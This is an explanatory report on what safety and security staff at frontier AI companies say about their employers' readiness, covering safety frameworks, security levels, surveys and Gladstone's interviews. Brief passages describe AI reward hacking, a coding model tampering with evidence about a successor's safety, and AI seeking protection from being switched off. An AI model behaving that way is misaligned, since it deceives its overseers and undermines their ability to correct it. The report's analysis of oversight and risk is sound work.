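# What safety and security staff at AI companies say about their employers' readiness

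## Who the staff are and what readiness means

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Current and former safety and security staff at these companies often say that their employers are not ready for the systems they are building. How much weight to give such a statement depends on the speaker's job, how much of the company the speaker can see from it, and what the speaker means by "ready".

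Any current or former employee, from researcher to accountant, counts as an insider. Safety staff are a smaller group who test models for dangerous abilities, study how to make models behave as intended, or write the rules for releasing them. Security staff protect the company's models, code and computers from theft, sabotage and misuse by outsiders or colleagues.

### The main jobs

Testers try to find out what harm a model could do, through misuse or on its own, before it is released to the public. They begin with a threat model, a plausible path from an ability to a catastrophe, and build tests for the steps along it. For biological weapons, this can mean writing questions with biologists and comparing the model's answers with those of experts, or running trials of how much the model helps novices, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit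 that measures what AI systems can do. A tester learns early how capable a new model is in one subject, but may know little about its abilities in related subjects.

OpenAI divides this work by type of risk. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this, but it is undisputed that separate senior people oversee biological risk and cyber risk, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team*. OpenAI says they report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain, as does the lead on AI self-improvement.

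Alignment researchers work on making models behave as intended and stay responsive to human oversight. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) separates this work from monitoring, which catches bad behaviour as it happens, and from security measures, which limit what a model can reach. A typical problem is reward hacking, where a model scores well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. Alignment researchers probably know best which methods work and how often they fail, but their job doesn't give them special insight into whether a thief could copy the model or how executives weigh a delay against a rival's launch.

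Staff who prevent misuse monitor what customers do with released models and help build the automated filters that block dangerous requests. Their evidence comes from actual abuse. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using the company's model Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. The company then gathered its scattered rules on deception into one section. Staff can learn a lot from such cases about misuse of their company's own services, but much less about unreleased models and almost nothing about what someone might do with a stolen copy.

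Policy staff draft the rules and deal with governments. They know what the company has promised, and often what else it considered promising but decided against. They depend on colleagues for technical facts, and someone else usually makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

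Information security staff guard the model weights above all else. These are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on protecting AI data centres, explains that theft would do more than lose the company money. A thief can remove the safety training, and the company loses all control over who uses the model and for what. Thiergart adds that security teams must now treat the models themselves as possible insider threats. Security staff see access logs, weak points and attempted break-ins, but they can guard a model well without knowing whether it is safe to use.

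Good security also limits what everyone else can see. Anthropic (2026) lists controls that it planned in October 2024, including several clearance levels, role-specific permissions, and research tools that give no direct access to the weights. At a company that fully followed such a plan, many employees could describe their own area accurately but would know about the rest only by hearsay. But Anthropic also commits to showing its full internal risk assessments to at least 200 employees, and lightly redacted versions to all staff with regular clearance.

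### Four questions inside one word

Readiness means having the methods, people, rules and security to handle the risks of the models a company has or expects to build soon. That is really four questions, and insiders often run them together:

1. Does anyone know how to make the models safe?
2. Does the company have the people and the time to do it?
3. Will its rules hold under pressure?
4. Could it stop theft of its models?

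Staff who say their company lacks the know-how are describing the state of a science. That problem applies to every company at once, and hiring more people at one of them will not quickly change it. A lack of people or time is a complaint about one employer, and money or a later release date could fix it. Judging whether rules will hold partly means predicting what executives will do, and rather few employees are present when a rule conflicts with a deadline. Whether a company can prevent theft depends on who is attempting it.

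Suppose a specialist in biological misuse has built a filter that, in her judgment, reliably stops a model from helping with known pathogens. Her company sets a release date that leaves her team time to test the filter only in English. She would say that people know how to make the model safe against this hazard, but that her employer has not left time to do it. A survey that asked only whether her company is "prepared" would record just one of these two judgments.

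Outside graders also divide readiness into parts, though differently. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, has a panel of experts grade companies separately in six domains, including safety frameworks, governance, and plans for controlling highly advanced AI.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

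A safety framework is a published policy that sets out which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published its first that September. Sixteen companies committed to the practice at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published such a framework.

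A framework is essentially a set of if-then rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal version drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The company first states how much risk it will accept. It then sets a measurable threshold for a sign of danger, and a measurable standard of protection that it must meet if that threshold is crossed. If it cannot meet the standard, the company pauses. The framework should also make clear who decides and who checks.

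Frameworks began as voluntary promises but are now subject to law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Companies that sign the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act must give their frameworks to the AI Office.

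Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a useful example. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in early December. It names four thresholds:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
- A model could stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need in order to develop a new weapon of that kind.
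- People rely heavily on AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and enough independence and guile that serious sabotage is plausible.
- AI could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself.

For the last of these, Anthropic currently tests only AI research. It would consider the line crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of employing them, or if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. The policy defines doubling as one year bringing as much progress as two years would have brought before. If a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9 (3 from more hardware times 3 from better algorithms), a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

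The policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold and what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic's plans differ from these industry-wide recommendations, which it says it cannot commit to following on its own. This is a change from earlier versions of the policy. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped alone, careless companies would set the pace of development.

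Every three to six months, Anthropic's in-house experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models, and colleagues look for flaws in it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company, receive the report afterwards. Their explicit approval is required if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk its rivals already create. The people who write the report therefore do not decide what to do about it. This matters when weighing staff testimony, because someone could respect the analysis and still doubt the decision.

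OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model rated High must have adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical needs them during development too. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model still in preparation, might have Critical cyberattack abilities, and began requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

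### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes it as a separate stage between research, where the company keeps models in isolated environments, and release to customers. At this stage, a model can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and computing infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account of the document.

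A chatbot's bad answer reaches one user, but a model that writes a company's code could affect how the next model is trained. According to Anthropic's policy, the coding model might also tamper with the evidence people use to judge whether the next model is safe.

Company rules cover internal models unevenly. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed in public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, has a section on the review done before internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. An insider who says a company is not ready may be thinking of a model that no outsider has used,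 and outsiders will struggle to check the claim.

### The five security levels

Talk about theft needs a scale, since no company can stop every attacker and almost any company can stop some. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues supplied the usual one in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the American research institute RAND. Each security level (SL) describes the attackers whom a company's defences would probably defeat:

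- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals who make a moderate effort and take whatever target is easy.
- SL3: organised cybercrime groups, and employees who turn against the company.
- SL4: the standard operations of the world's most capable state hacking organisations.
- SL5: the operations to which those same organisations give top priority, though at this level the claim is only that the defences could plausibly hold.

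The scale covers model weights but not research methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a parallel set of levels for these methods, which are harder to protect because a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them.

### The kinds of evidence

Surveys can show how common a view is, but their accuracy depends on the response rate (the share of invited people who take part) and on selection bias (the error that arises when people who respond differ from those who don't). Interview studies involve fewer people but are better at revealing their reasons, including where someone says yes to one of the four questions and no to another. Security specialists, many of them outsiders, can compare a company's defences with what known attackers can do.

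When staff speak under their own names, as in resignations, testimony and other public statements, readers can hold them to account and compare their claims with their job histories. An open letter shows how many people are willing to sign the same text. Anonymous accounts in the press can reveal what people would not say openly, perhaps because of a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which an employee promises not to criticise the company. But readers have to trust the journalist about who spoke and how many agreed.

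Company records are useful for checking whether the events staff complain about happened. Surveys of safety and security workers in other industries offer a baseline, since people whose job is to look for danger may report a lot of it wherever they work.

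## Surveys that include AI company staff

Hardly anyone has surveyed safety and security staff at AI companies about whether their employers are ready. The large published surveys cover AI researchers in general, most of whom work at universities, and focus on AI's effects on the world. One survey does include questions for frontier company staff about their own workplaces, but its results do not seem to have been published. Companies also poll their own employees, but mostly about what a model can do rather than whether the company can handle it.

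### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey

The survey closest to this report's subject is run by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection for AI employees who raise concerns. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the structure and questions. In June 2026 the survey was open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta, according to its website. The core questionnaire takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. Staff who would rather talk can book an encrypted interview.

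The questions cover whether staff know of concerns someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how concerns are evaluated, and which channels exist for disclosing them. Most of these are about whether a company's rules will hold under pressure, and have little to do with whether anyone knows how to make the models safe or whether a thief could copy them.

AIWI has to confirm that respondents work at these companies without learning who they are. It describes four checks:

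- It recruits through particular routes, which give a first indication of who a respondent is and where they work.
- It looks at how people move through the survey, including inconsistent navigation.
- It includes apparently trivial questions that only someone working inside these companies should be able to answer.
- After the survey closes, it removes responses that contradict themselves in ways that suggest bad faith.

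These checks should catch pranksters and most bots, but they would probably be less reliable against a recent ex-employee or a contractor who knows the office well. Repeat answers could also be a problem, because AIWI says it doesn't track IP addresses or set cookies, the usual ways to spot someone who responds twice. AIWI also promises "no metadata collection" but says elsewhere on the same page that it monitors metadata on survey completion. This presumably means things like timing, which needn't identify anyone, but a nervous employee might want AIWI to spell that out.

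Every question is optional, including the one about which company the respondent works for. That may encourage people to take part who otherwise wouldn't, but it makes the answers harder to sort by employer. AIWI says it will not compare or rank companies anyway, so that nobody gains by making their own employer look better or worse. A response rate will be hard to calculate because there is no fixed list of invited people. People with a grievance may be more inclined to answer a whistleblowing organisation.

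AIWI has promised a report. A search found no published results.

### The survey of more than 4,000 researchers

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a University College London survey that it describes as probably the largest of AI researchers so far. The survey team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to a public repository between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The survey was open from June 20 to July 22, 2024, so the answers are nearly two and a half years old.

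The stated response rate of 7.6% matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. Of those invited, 5.3% (5,318 people) finished it, and the analysis uses 4,260 responses, or 4.3%. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that a similar survey of AI scientists got about 8%, so the response rate is ordinary for the field, though low.

Of the respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. The other 23%, about 980 people, worked in industry or government. The researchers separated universities, firms and the public sector when they analysed people's worries, so the survey can broadly distinguish company staff from academics. But "firms" includes any business with someone who publishes on AI, from a frontier company to a carmaker. The survey has no separate category for frontier companies or their safety teams.

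Respondents were generally positive about AI. About 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. In a separate survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. Researchers and the public nevertheless chose the same three leading harms from a list: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). About 4% named alignment and control, and 3% named existential risk.

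Respondents could choose only one worry, so the 97% who didn't choose existential risk weren't necessarily dismissing it. A person can think a catastrophe fairly likely and still worry more about fake news this year. The answers also don't show what respondents think of their employers. Someone at a frontier company who answered "malicious use" may think her own company's filters are excellent and everyone else's are poor.

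There is some evidence that working in industry affects people's answers. Tech Brew (2025) covered early results from what appears to be the same survey. A quarter of respondents in industry thought AI companies should be free to train on any publicly available data, compared with a fifth of the British public. Academics sided with the public, and were even more likely than the public to say that companies should need explicit permission from the original creators. The gap between industry and the public is modest and concerns a rule that directly affects AI companies' costs, so it is weak evidence that industry staff are equally lenient about safety.

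Tech Brew reported that four in ten of the survey's respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favour.

### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts, a research group focused on existential risk, has asked researchers for probabilities, which led to very different headlines. Its 2023 survey gathered answers from 2,778 people who had published at major AI conferences or in journals. The group had invited about 20,000 people, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, so roughly one in seven took part.

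One question in the AI Impacts survey asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the 1,321 answers to this version of the question. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Across the survey's different wordings of the question, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome this bad ranged from 38% to 51%.

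Critics quoted by Scientific American objected that framing the question this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human survival. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly complain that demanding one number treats researchers as people who can see the future and hides how unsure they are. They have a point, since few people have a settled estimate of the chance of human extinction, and some will give a number mainly because the survey asks for one. Their own open question has the opposite weakness, because respondents answer with what comes to mind first, which may leave out serious risks.

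Neither kind of question would help much in judging readiness. A researcher who estimates a 20% risk may think it is that high because every company is careless, because rivals can't agree to slow down, or because the technical problem is very hard, and the estimate doesn't show which.

Both surveys used published papers to find people to invite. Many alignment researchers publish, but people who guard model weights or write release rules usually have less reason to, and some of their work has to stay secret. A survey like this could reach thousands of AI researchers and still include hardly any security staff.

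### The November 2026 survey

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), a November 7 article in the online news outlet Digital Journal, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Several searches failed to find the original survey, so its sponsor, sample size, response rate and exact questions are unclear. It is also unclear what share of respondents work at AI companies and whether anyone analysed their answers separately.

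Those details could greatly change what the result means. "Slowing or stopping" combines two different policies, and far more people may want a few months' delay than a halt. It also matters whether respondents were thinking of their own country, all countries together, or one company acting alone. Someone might support an international slowdown but strongly oppose a pause by her employer alone.

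Even if all of this were settled, a wish for slower progress would be only indirect evidence about readiness. People may think companies need more time, but they also want to slow AI down because of jobs, energy use or the concentration of power. For now, the figure is a reason to look for the survey, but is weak evidence on its own.

### Surveys that get a little closer

Some smaller studies distinguish safety specialists from other researchers or ask directly about AI companies, though not about the respondent's employer.

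*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, about one in ten of whom replied. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 100 were PhD students. The study compares safety researchers, other AI researchers and AI engineers, which is more useful here than comparing industry with academia. About 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all seek things like resources and protection from being switched off. The respondents least familiar with such ideas also tended to be the least worried.

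Safety staff know the arguments better than most researchers, which is a reason to listen to them. But people who already find the arguments convincing are more likely to study them and take jobs in safety, so some of their difference in opinion from other researchers may predate their jobs.

Researchers at the University of Queensland and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed 272 experts from industry, academia, government and the community. Their main finding, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), is that the experts see AI as a severe threat to national security, finance and the information technology sector. MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, adds that the experts put catastrophic risks far above the levels that society normally tolerates. The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts usually answer in several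 rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. This method is good for refining a group's judgment about a hazard, but less good for finding out how many employees hold a view, because the group is selected for expertise and its members influence one another.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a September and October 2019 survey of 524 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences. It asked how much they trusted various organisations to develop and manage AI in the public interest. Respondents had a lot of trust in scientific and international organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies and low trust in Facebook, now Meta. This comes closer to readiness than a question about extinction, since it concerns the conduct of particular organisations. But the results show how the whole field saw these companies,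 and respondents who worked at one company were outsiders to the others. The survey also predates ChatGPT, safety frameworks and most of today's safety teams.

### What companies should do: the GovAI survey

In spring 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, surveyed people who knew the frontier companies much better. Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from companies, universities and civil society, and 51 (55%) responded. They published the results that year as *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people across most mental work.

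Respondents rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, and on average agreed with all of them. For five practices, 98% agreed somewhat or strongly: assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous abilities, outside audits, restrictions on how customers use models, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. One of the more demanding statements was that a company's information security should eventually match or exceed that of intelligence agencies.

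Company staff agreed with the statements more strongly, on average, than respondents from universities or civil society did, even though the burden would fall on their employers. The experts from companies were hand-picked, and many probably worked on safety or policy, so they may have been endorsing measures they were already trying to get adopted. Some of the practices were also under way at the leading companies, which made them easy to support.

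All 50 statements are about what AI companies should do. An employee who strongly agrees that companies should have security like an intelligence agency's might think her own employer is close to that standard or far from it. The survey is mainly useful as a historical record that insiders and outsiders already broadly agreed on what good practice would involve in 2023, before most companies had published a safety framework. A survey of readiness would need to give company staff the same list and ask which items their employer does, and how well.

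### Polls that companies run on their own staff

Companies survey their own employees and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic has used such surveys to judge whether a model can do its researchers' work, partly because models came to get nearly full marks on the usual tests, and scores that high no longer measure how far a model is from replacing a person.

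Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a poll of 16 staff. By Anthropic's final count, none of them believed that three months of better tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Some had initially given answers that suggested otherwise, but when Anthropic followed up, they said they had been thinking of an easier standard or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

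Following up like this is sensible, since people often misread survey questions. But when an employer rechecks only the answers that point towards a threshold, the number of those answers can only fall. The employer would miss anyone who said no because they had imagined a harder standard.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a similar poll of 18 staff about a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it an even chance of becoming one with three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with respondents, as it had the time before, but this time it reported the original numbers.

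These samples are very small. If one in six of a company's researchers believed a model could replace a junior colleague, a random sample of 16 would still miss all of them about one time in twenty. The samples are also unlikely to be random, because it makes sense to ask people who have used the new model heavily. They know its failures best, but they may also like it most.

The Mythos Preview card also reported that staff rated their own productivity at about four times what it would be without AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this as evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but says the figure is probably too high. People are poor judges of their own productivity. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Today's tools are much better, so that slowdown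 is out of date, but people may well still overestimate how much AI helps them.

"Productivity" is also ambiguous. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, it asked how much more value they were creating with AI, because speed can be misleading. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of days, but if she would not have built it without AI, the gain in value could be small. Working four times as fast on some tasks therefore doesn't necessarily produce four times as much research.

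Anthropic has also directly compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This is a narrower measure than productivity, but it is a useful check on self-assessment because it doesn't depend on staff estimating how their week would have gone without the tool.

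In August 2025, Anthropic ran a larger survey, asking 132 of its engineers and researchers how AI was changing their jobs, and interviewed 53. They reported using Claude in about 60% of their work and being around 50% more productive as a result. Some worried about losing their skills or eventually automating themselves out of a job. The questions differed from those in the system cards, so the 50% increase cannot be compared directly with the fourfold productivity reported eight months later.

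An AI company's poll of its own staff is good evidence of what well-informed users think a model can do, often before anyone outside the company has tried it. It is weaker evidence about the company itself, mainly because the questions are about the model. An employee who says a model can replace a junior researcher has identified something the company needs to be ready for, but hasn't said whether the company is ready. The company also chooses the respondents, writes the questions and decides what to publish, and a yes answer may commit it to stronger safeguards. Staff may also find it hard to be frank if colleagues can identify their answers.

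Unlike outside survey teams, companies have a full list of their own staff. Anthropic or OpenAI could ask every member of its safety and security teams about readiness, have an independent body collect the answers, and publish the response rate with the results. That would do more to show how common the doubts are than another survey of conference authors.

### General risk and the respondent's own employer

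| Survey | Questions about AI or its risks in general | Questions about the respondent's own employer | Company staff in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIWI, 2026 | Understanding of concerns across the industry | How concerns are raised and evaluated, and what stops people speaking up | Frontier company staff only; no published results found |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 survey | Benefits, harms and greatest worry | None among the main questions on risk | Firms separated from universities, but not frontier companies from other firms |
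| AI Impacts, 2023 | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | None in the extinction question | Sample drawn from published researchers |
| November 2026 survey reported by Sandle | Slowing or stopping frontier development | Unknown | Unknown |
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025 | Catastrophic risk and knowledge of safety ideas | None in the reported findings | Safety researchers, other researchers and engineers compared |
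| University of Queensland and MIT, 2026 | Severity of different AI risks | None in the reported findings | Industry experts included |
| *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2019 survey | Trust in organisations, including named companies | No specific question about readiness | Sample drawn from published researchers |
| GovAI, 2023 | What companies building AGI should do | None; it did not ask what they actually do | Compared with universities and civil society |
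| Anthropic's staff polls, 2025–2026 | None in the reported results | What the employer's models can do, and their effect on work | Anthropic staff only |

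## Interview studies with current and former staff

Two outside studies drew on interviews with staff at frontier AI companies. Gladstone AI, a four-person firm that briefs governments on AI risk, spoke to more than 200 people for a 2024 report to the US State Department. In 2025, a small research team interviewed 25 AI researchers about the prospect of AI systems doing AI research. Gladstone's report addressed readiness much more directly, but the 2025 study explained its methods far better.

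### Gladstone AI's report for the State Department

A State Department bureau that works on weapons proliferation commissioned *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) in October 2022 and paid $250,000 for it, according to VentureBeat. Harris, Harris and Beall list the groups they consulted over thirteen months: officials from the US, UK and Canadian governments, large cloud providers, AI safety organisations, security and computing experts, and "formal and informal contacts" at frontier companies. They call these consultations conversations, though news reports often call them interviews.

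Neither Harris and colleagues' summary nor the press coverage gives the number of company employees interviewed.

Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, explained in GZERO's *Avoiding extinction* how the team chose its interviewees. He said the team already knew the field's main contributors, many of them personally, and looked for a range of informed opinion, including from people sceptical about AI risk. At the leading companies, it spoke to executives and to members of the policy, safety and capabilities teams (capabilities teams make models more powerful). The interviewees therefore included at least some safety staff, which cannot be confirmed for most surveys.

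Other employees approached Gladstone themselves. *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, includes a thread in which Edouard Harris, a co-author of the report, writes that many researchers "came forward on condition of anonymity". Jeremie Harris told TIME that Gladstone had become a clearing house for researchers who doubted that their employers' current path would avoid a catastrophe. These researchers may have said things nobody would say in public, but people who come forward are probably more worried than colleagues who don't, so their accounts are a poor way to learn how many people at a company share the doubts.

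### What employees told Gladstone

*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) set out the main complaints in TIME. One employee worried about what Gladstone summarised as a "lax approach to safety" that came from a wish not to slow down work on more powerful systems. Another thought their company lacked adequate measures to control a highly capable AI, even though it expected to build one soon.

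In another story, a company tested newly improved AI agents with no monitoring or controls, though it did not understand their abilities well. Mowshowitz thought that the danger at the time was probably minimal but that the practice set a very bad precedent.

Jeremie Harris told TIME that some employees were extremely concerned about how managers' incentives affected key decisions, and that those who followed the risks most closely were often the most worried. He told GZERO that companies were under pressure to build more powerful systems faster, and were increasingly hiring people who cared more about capabilities than risks. But he said that many executives and staff wanted a more balanced approach and would welcome government safeguards. By his account, some managers share the worry but feel unable to slow down while their rivals carry on.

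Gladstone's broadest claim about staff opinion is that many technical employees privately judged that security at many frontier companies could not withstand a sustained attempt by a sophisticated attacker to steal intellectual property. Gladstone thought such attempts would probably succeed unless the US government directly helped the companies, and might have succeeded already. "Many" could mean almost any number, and a "sophisticated attacker" could fall anywhere from SL3 to SL5 on RAND's scale.

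That June, after further meetings with insiders, the Harris brothers told The Washington Times (2024) that employees took their laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work, and that some people ran experiments with models on laptops without proper supervision. In another case, a company's security official reportedly told an AI worker that Chinese theft was not a concern because no Chinese model of similar quality had appeared publicly.

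The last example is the most worrying, because a thief who has copied a valuable model has good reason to keep quiet about it. It is also hearsay, because an insider described the conversation to Edouard Harris, who told the newspaper. How serious the Starbucks story is depends on what the laptops could access. Writing code in a café is a much smaller problem if the model weights are behind separate controls.

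Edouard Harris also described a running joke at one company that its poor security helped the AI programmes of America's adversaries more than their own efforts did. He told The Washington Times that others were routinely stealing American work. Mowshowitz agreed that security was inadequate, but had pointed out in March that there were no reports of anyone stealing model weights, and guessed that nobody had seriously tried. Both could be right if thieves were taking research methods rather than weights. The Harris brothers' second report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, also covers espionage, and they discuss it in The Cognitive Revolution's *Securing Superintelligence*.

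Perrigo reports that an expert with direct knowledge of one company's practices told Gladstone the company was gaming its safety tests. Developers who know the test questions in advance can adjust a model until it passes. This may only hide a dangerous behaviour, which is easier than removing it. A capability threshold offers little protection if the company can prepare the model for the test meant to trigger it.

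### How much the quotations can show

Gladstone published excerpts without naming the speakers or their companies. Neither the executive summary nor the authors' press interviews explain how the excerpts were chosen. Readers can't tell whether the complaints about safety, containment and testing come from several companies or from a single badly run one.

Mowshowitz counted three personal accounts of weak safeguards against loss of control, from a pool of about 200 people. He wrote that a sceptic could reasonably assume these were the three most worried people and their biggest concerns. He wanted to know what percentage of those asked thought their company was unprepared. He had heard similar concerns from other sources and believed them, but thought the report would not persuade an informed reader who did not already believe them.

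Two hundred is too large a base for this comparison, though, because it includes government officials and outside experts, who don't work at AI companies. Three accounts would represent 3% of the company employees if Gladstone spoke to 100 of them, or 15% if it spoke to 20. Neither figure would include employees who shared the worry but weren't quoted.

In December 2023, Gladstone also asked "a handful" of frontier AI researchers how likely the world was to end up on a path to a catastrophic AI outcome during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. The poll is too small to show what researchers in general thought. The wording also makes the forecasts hard to score, because the world could get through 2024 without a disaster and still, in a pessimist's view, be on a path to one.

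### What the authors recommended, and how others replied

Harris and colleagues proposed five sets of measures:

- interim safeguards, including export controls on the AI supply chain and a government observatory to track advanced AI;
- training, warning systems and contingency plans for AI incidents;
- public funding for safety research, and official safety and security standards;
- a new regulator with the power to license AI development, backed by civil and criminal liability;
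- international law on AI safety, with an international agency to check that countries comply.

The most contested idea was a legal limit on the computing power used to train a model. Mowshowitz supported a system of tiers but thought the proposed thresholds were far too low, because they would have put GPT-4, already a year old, in the tier considered too dangerous to develop. Someone replying on Gladstone's behalf said the thresholds were only examples and that a regulator would set the real ones.

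The employees' statements support some of these proposals much better than others. If technical staff believe a determined thief could copy their work, that is a good reason to require stronger security. But that belief doesn't help a regulator decide how much computing power is too much, because that depends on evidence about the models.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic did not immediately respond to TIME's request for comment. In June, Google DeepMind told The Washington Times that it took security seriously and that safety had always been a core part of its work. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the newspaper. Google DeepMind's statement is too general to settle anything, but a detailed rebuttal would have been difficult because Gladstone, to protect its sources, would not say which companies the stories were about.

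The report carries a notice that its views are the authors' own, and the State Department later described Gladstone's work as one of many sources it might consult.

VentureBeat collected criticism of the research from the industry and elsewhere. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, declined to comment but pointed to a post that apparently called it unscientific. Someone replying to that post said a Twitter poll would give more representative data. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, noted that Edouard Harris had written with interest about the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment in which an AI causes disaster by pursuing a trivial goal. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, was more sympathetic in TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), seeing "a lot of hype" but also real threats.

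Mark Beall, the third author, had left Gladstone by the day the report came out, when he launched a political fundraising group to campaign for AI safety. Jeremie Harris said that the group was entirely independent of Gladstone, and that the firm had no outside funding and no ties to anyone with a stake in the result. The authors' commitments are a good reason to ask how they chose their quotations, but don't make the employees' accounts false. The complaint about representativeness is much more serious than the one about paperclips.

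### Field, Douglas and Krueger's interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 25 (14%) agreed. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies and four had left them. The others were nine academics, three people elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

All eleven current and former frontier company staff appear in the list of participants as research scientists, not specifically as safety staff. Some may have worked on alignment, but the list doesn't separate them from people who worked on making models more capable.

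The team recruited seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through relevant conference workshops. The other ten came through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. The team asked those participants to suggest people who had thought deeply about the subject or might disagree with them. This should bring in dissenting views, but it still favours people already interested in the subject.

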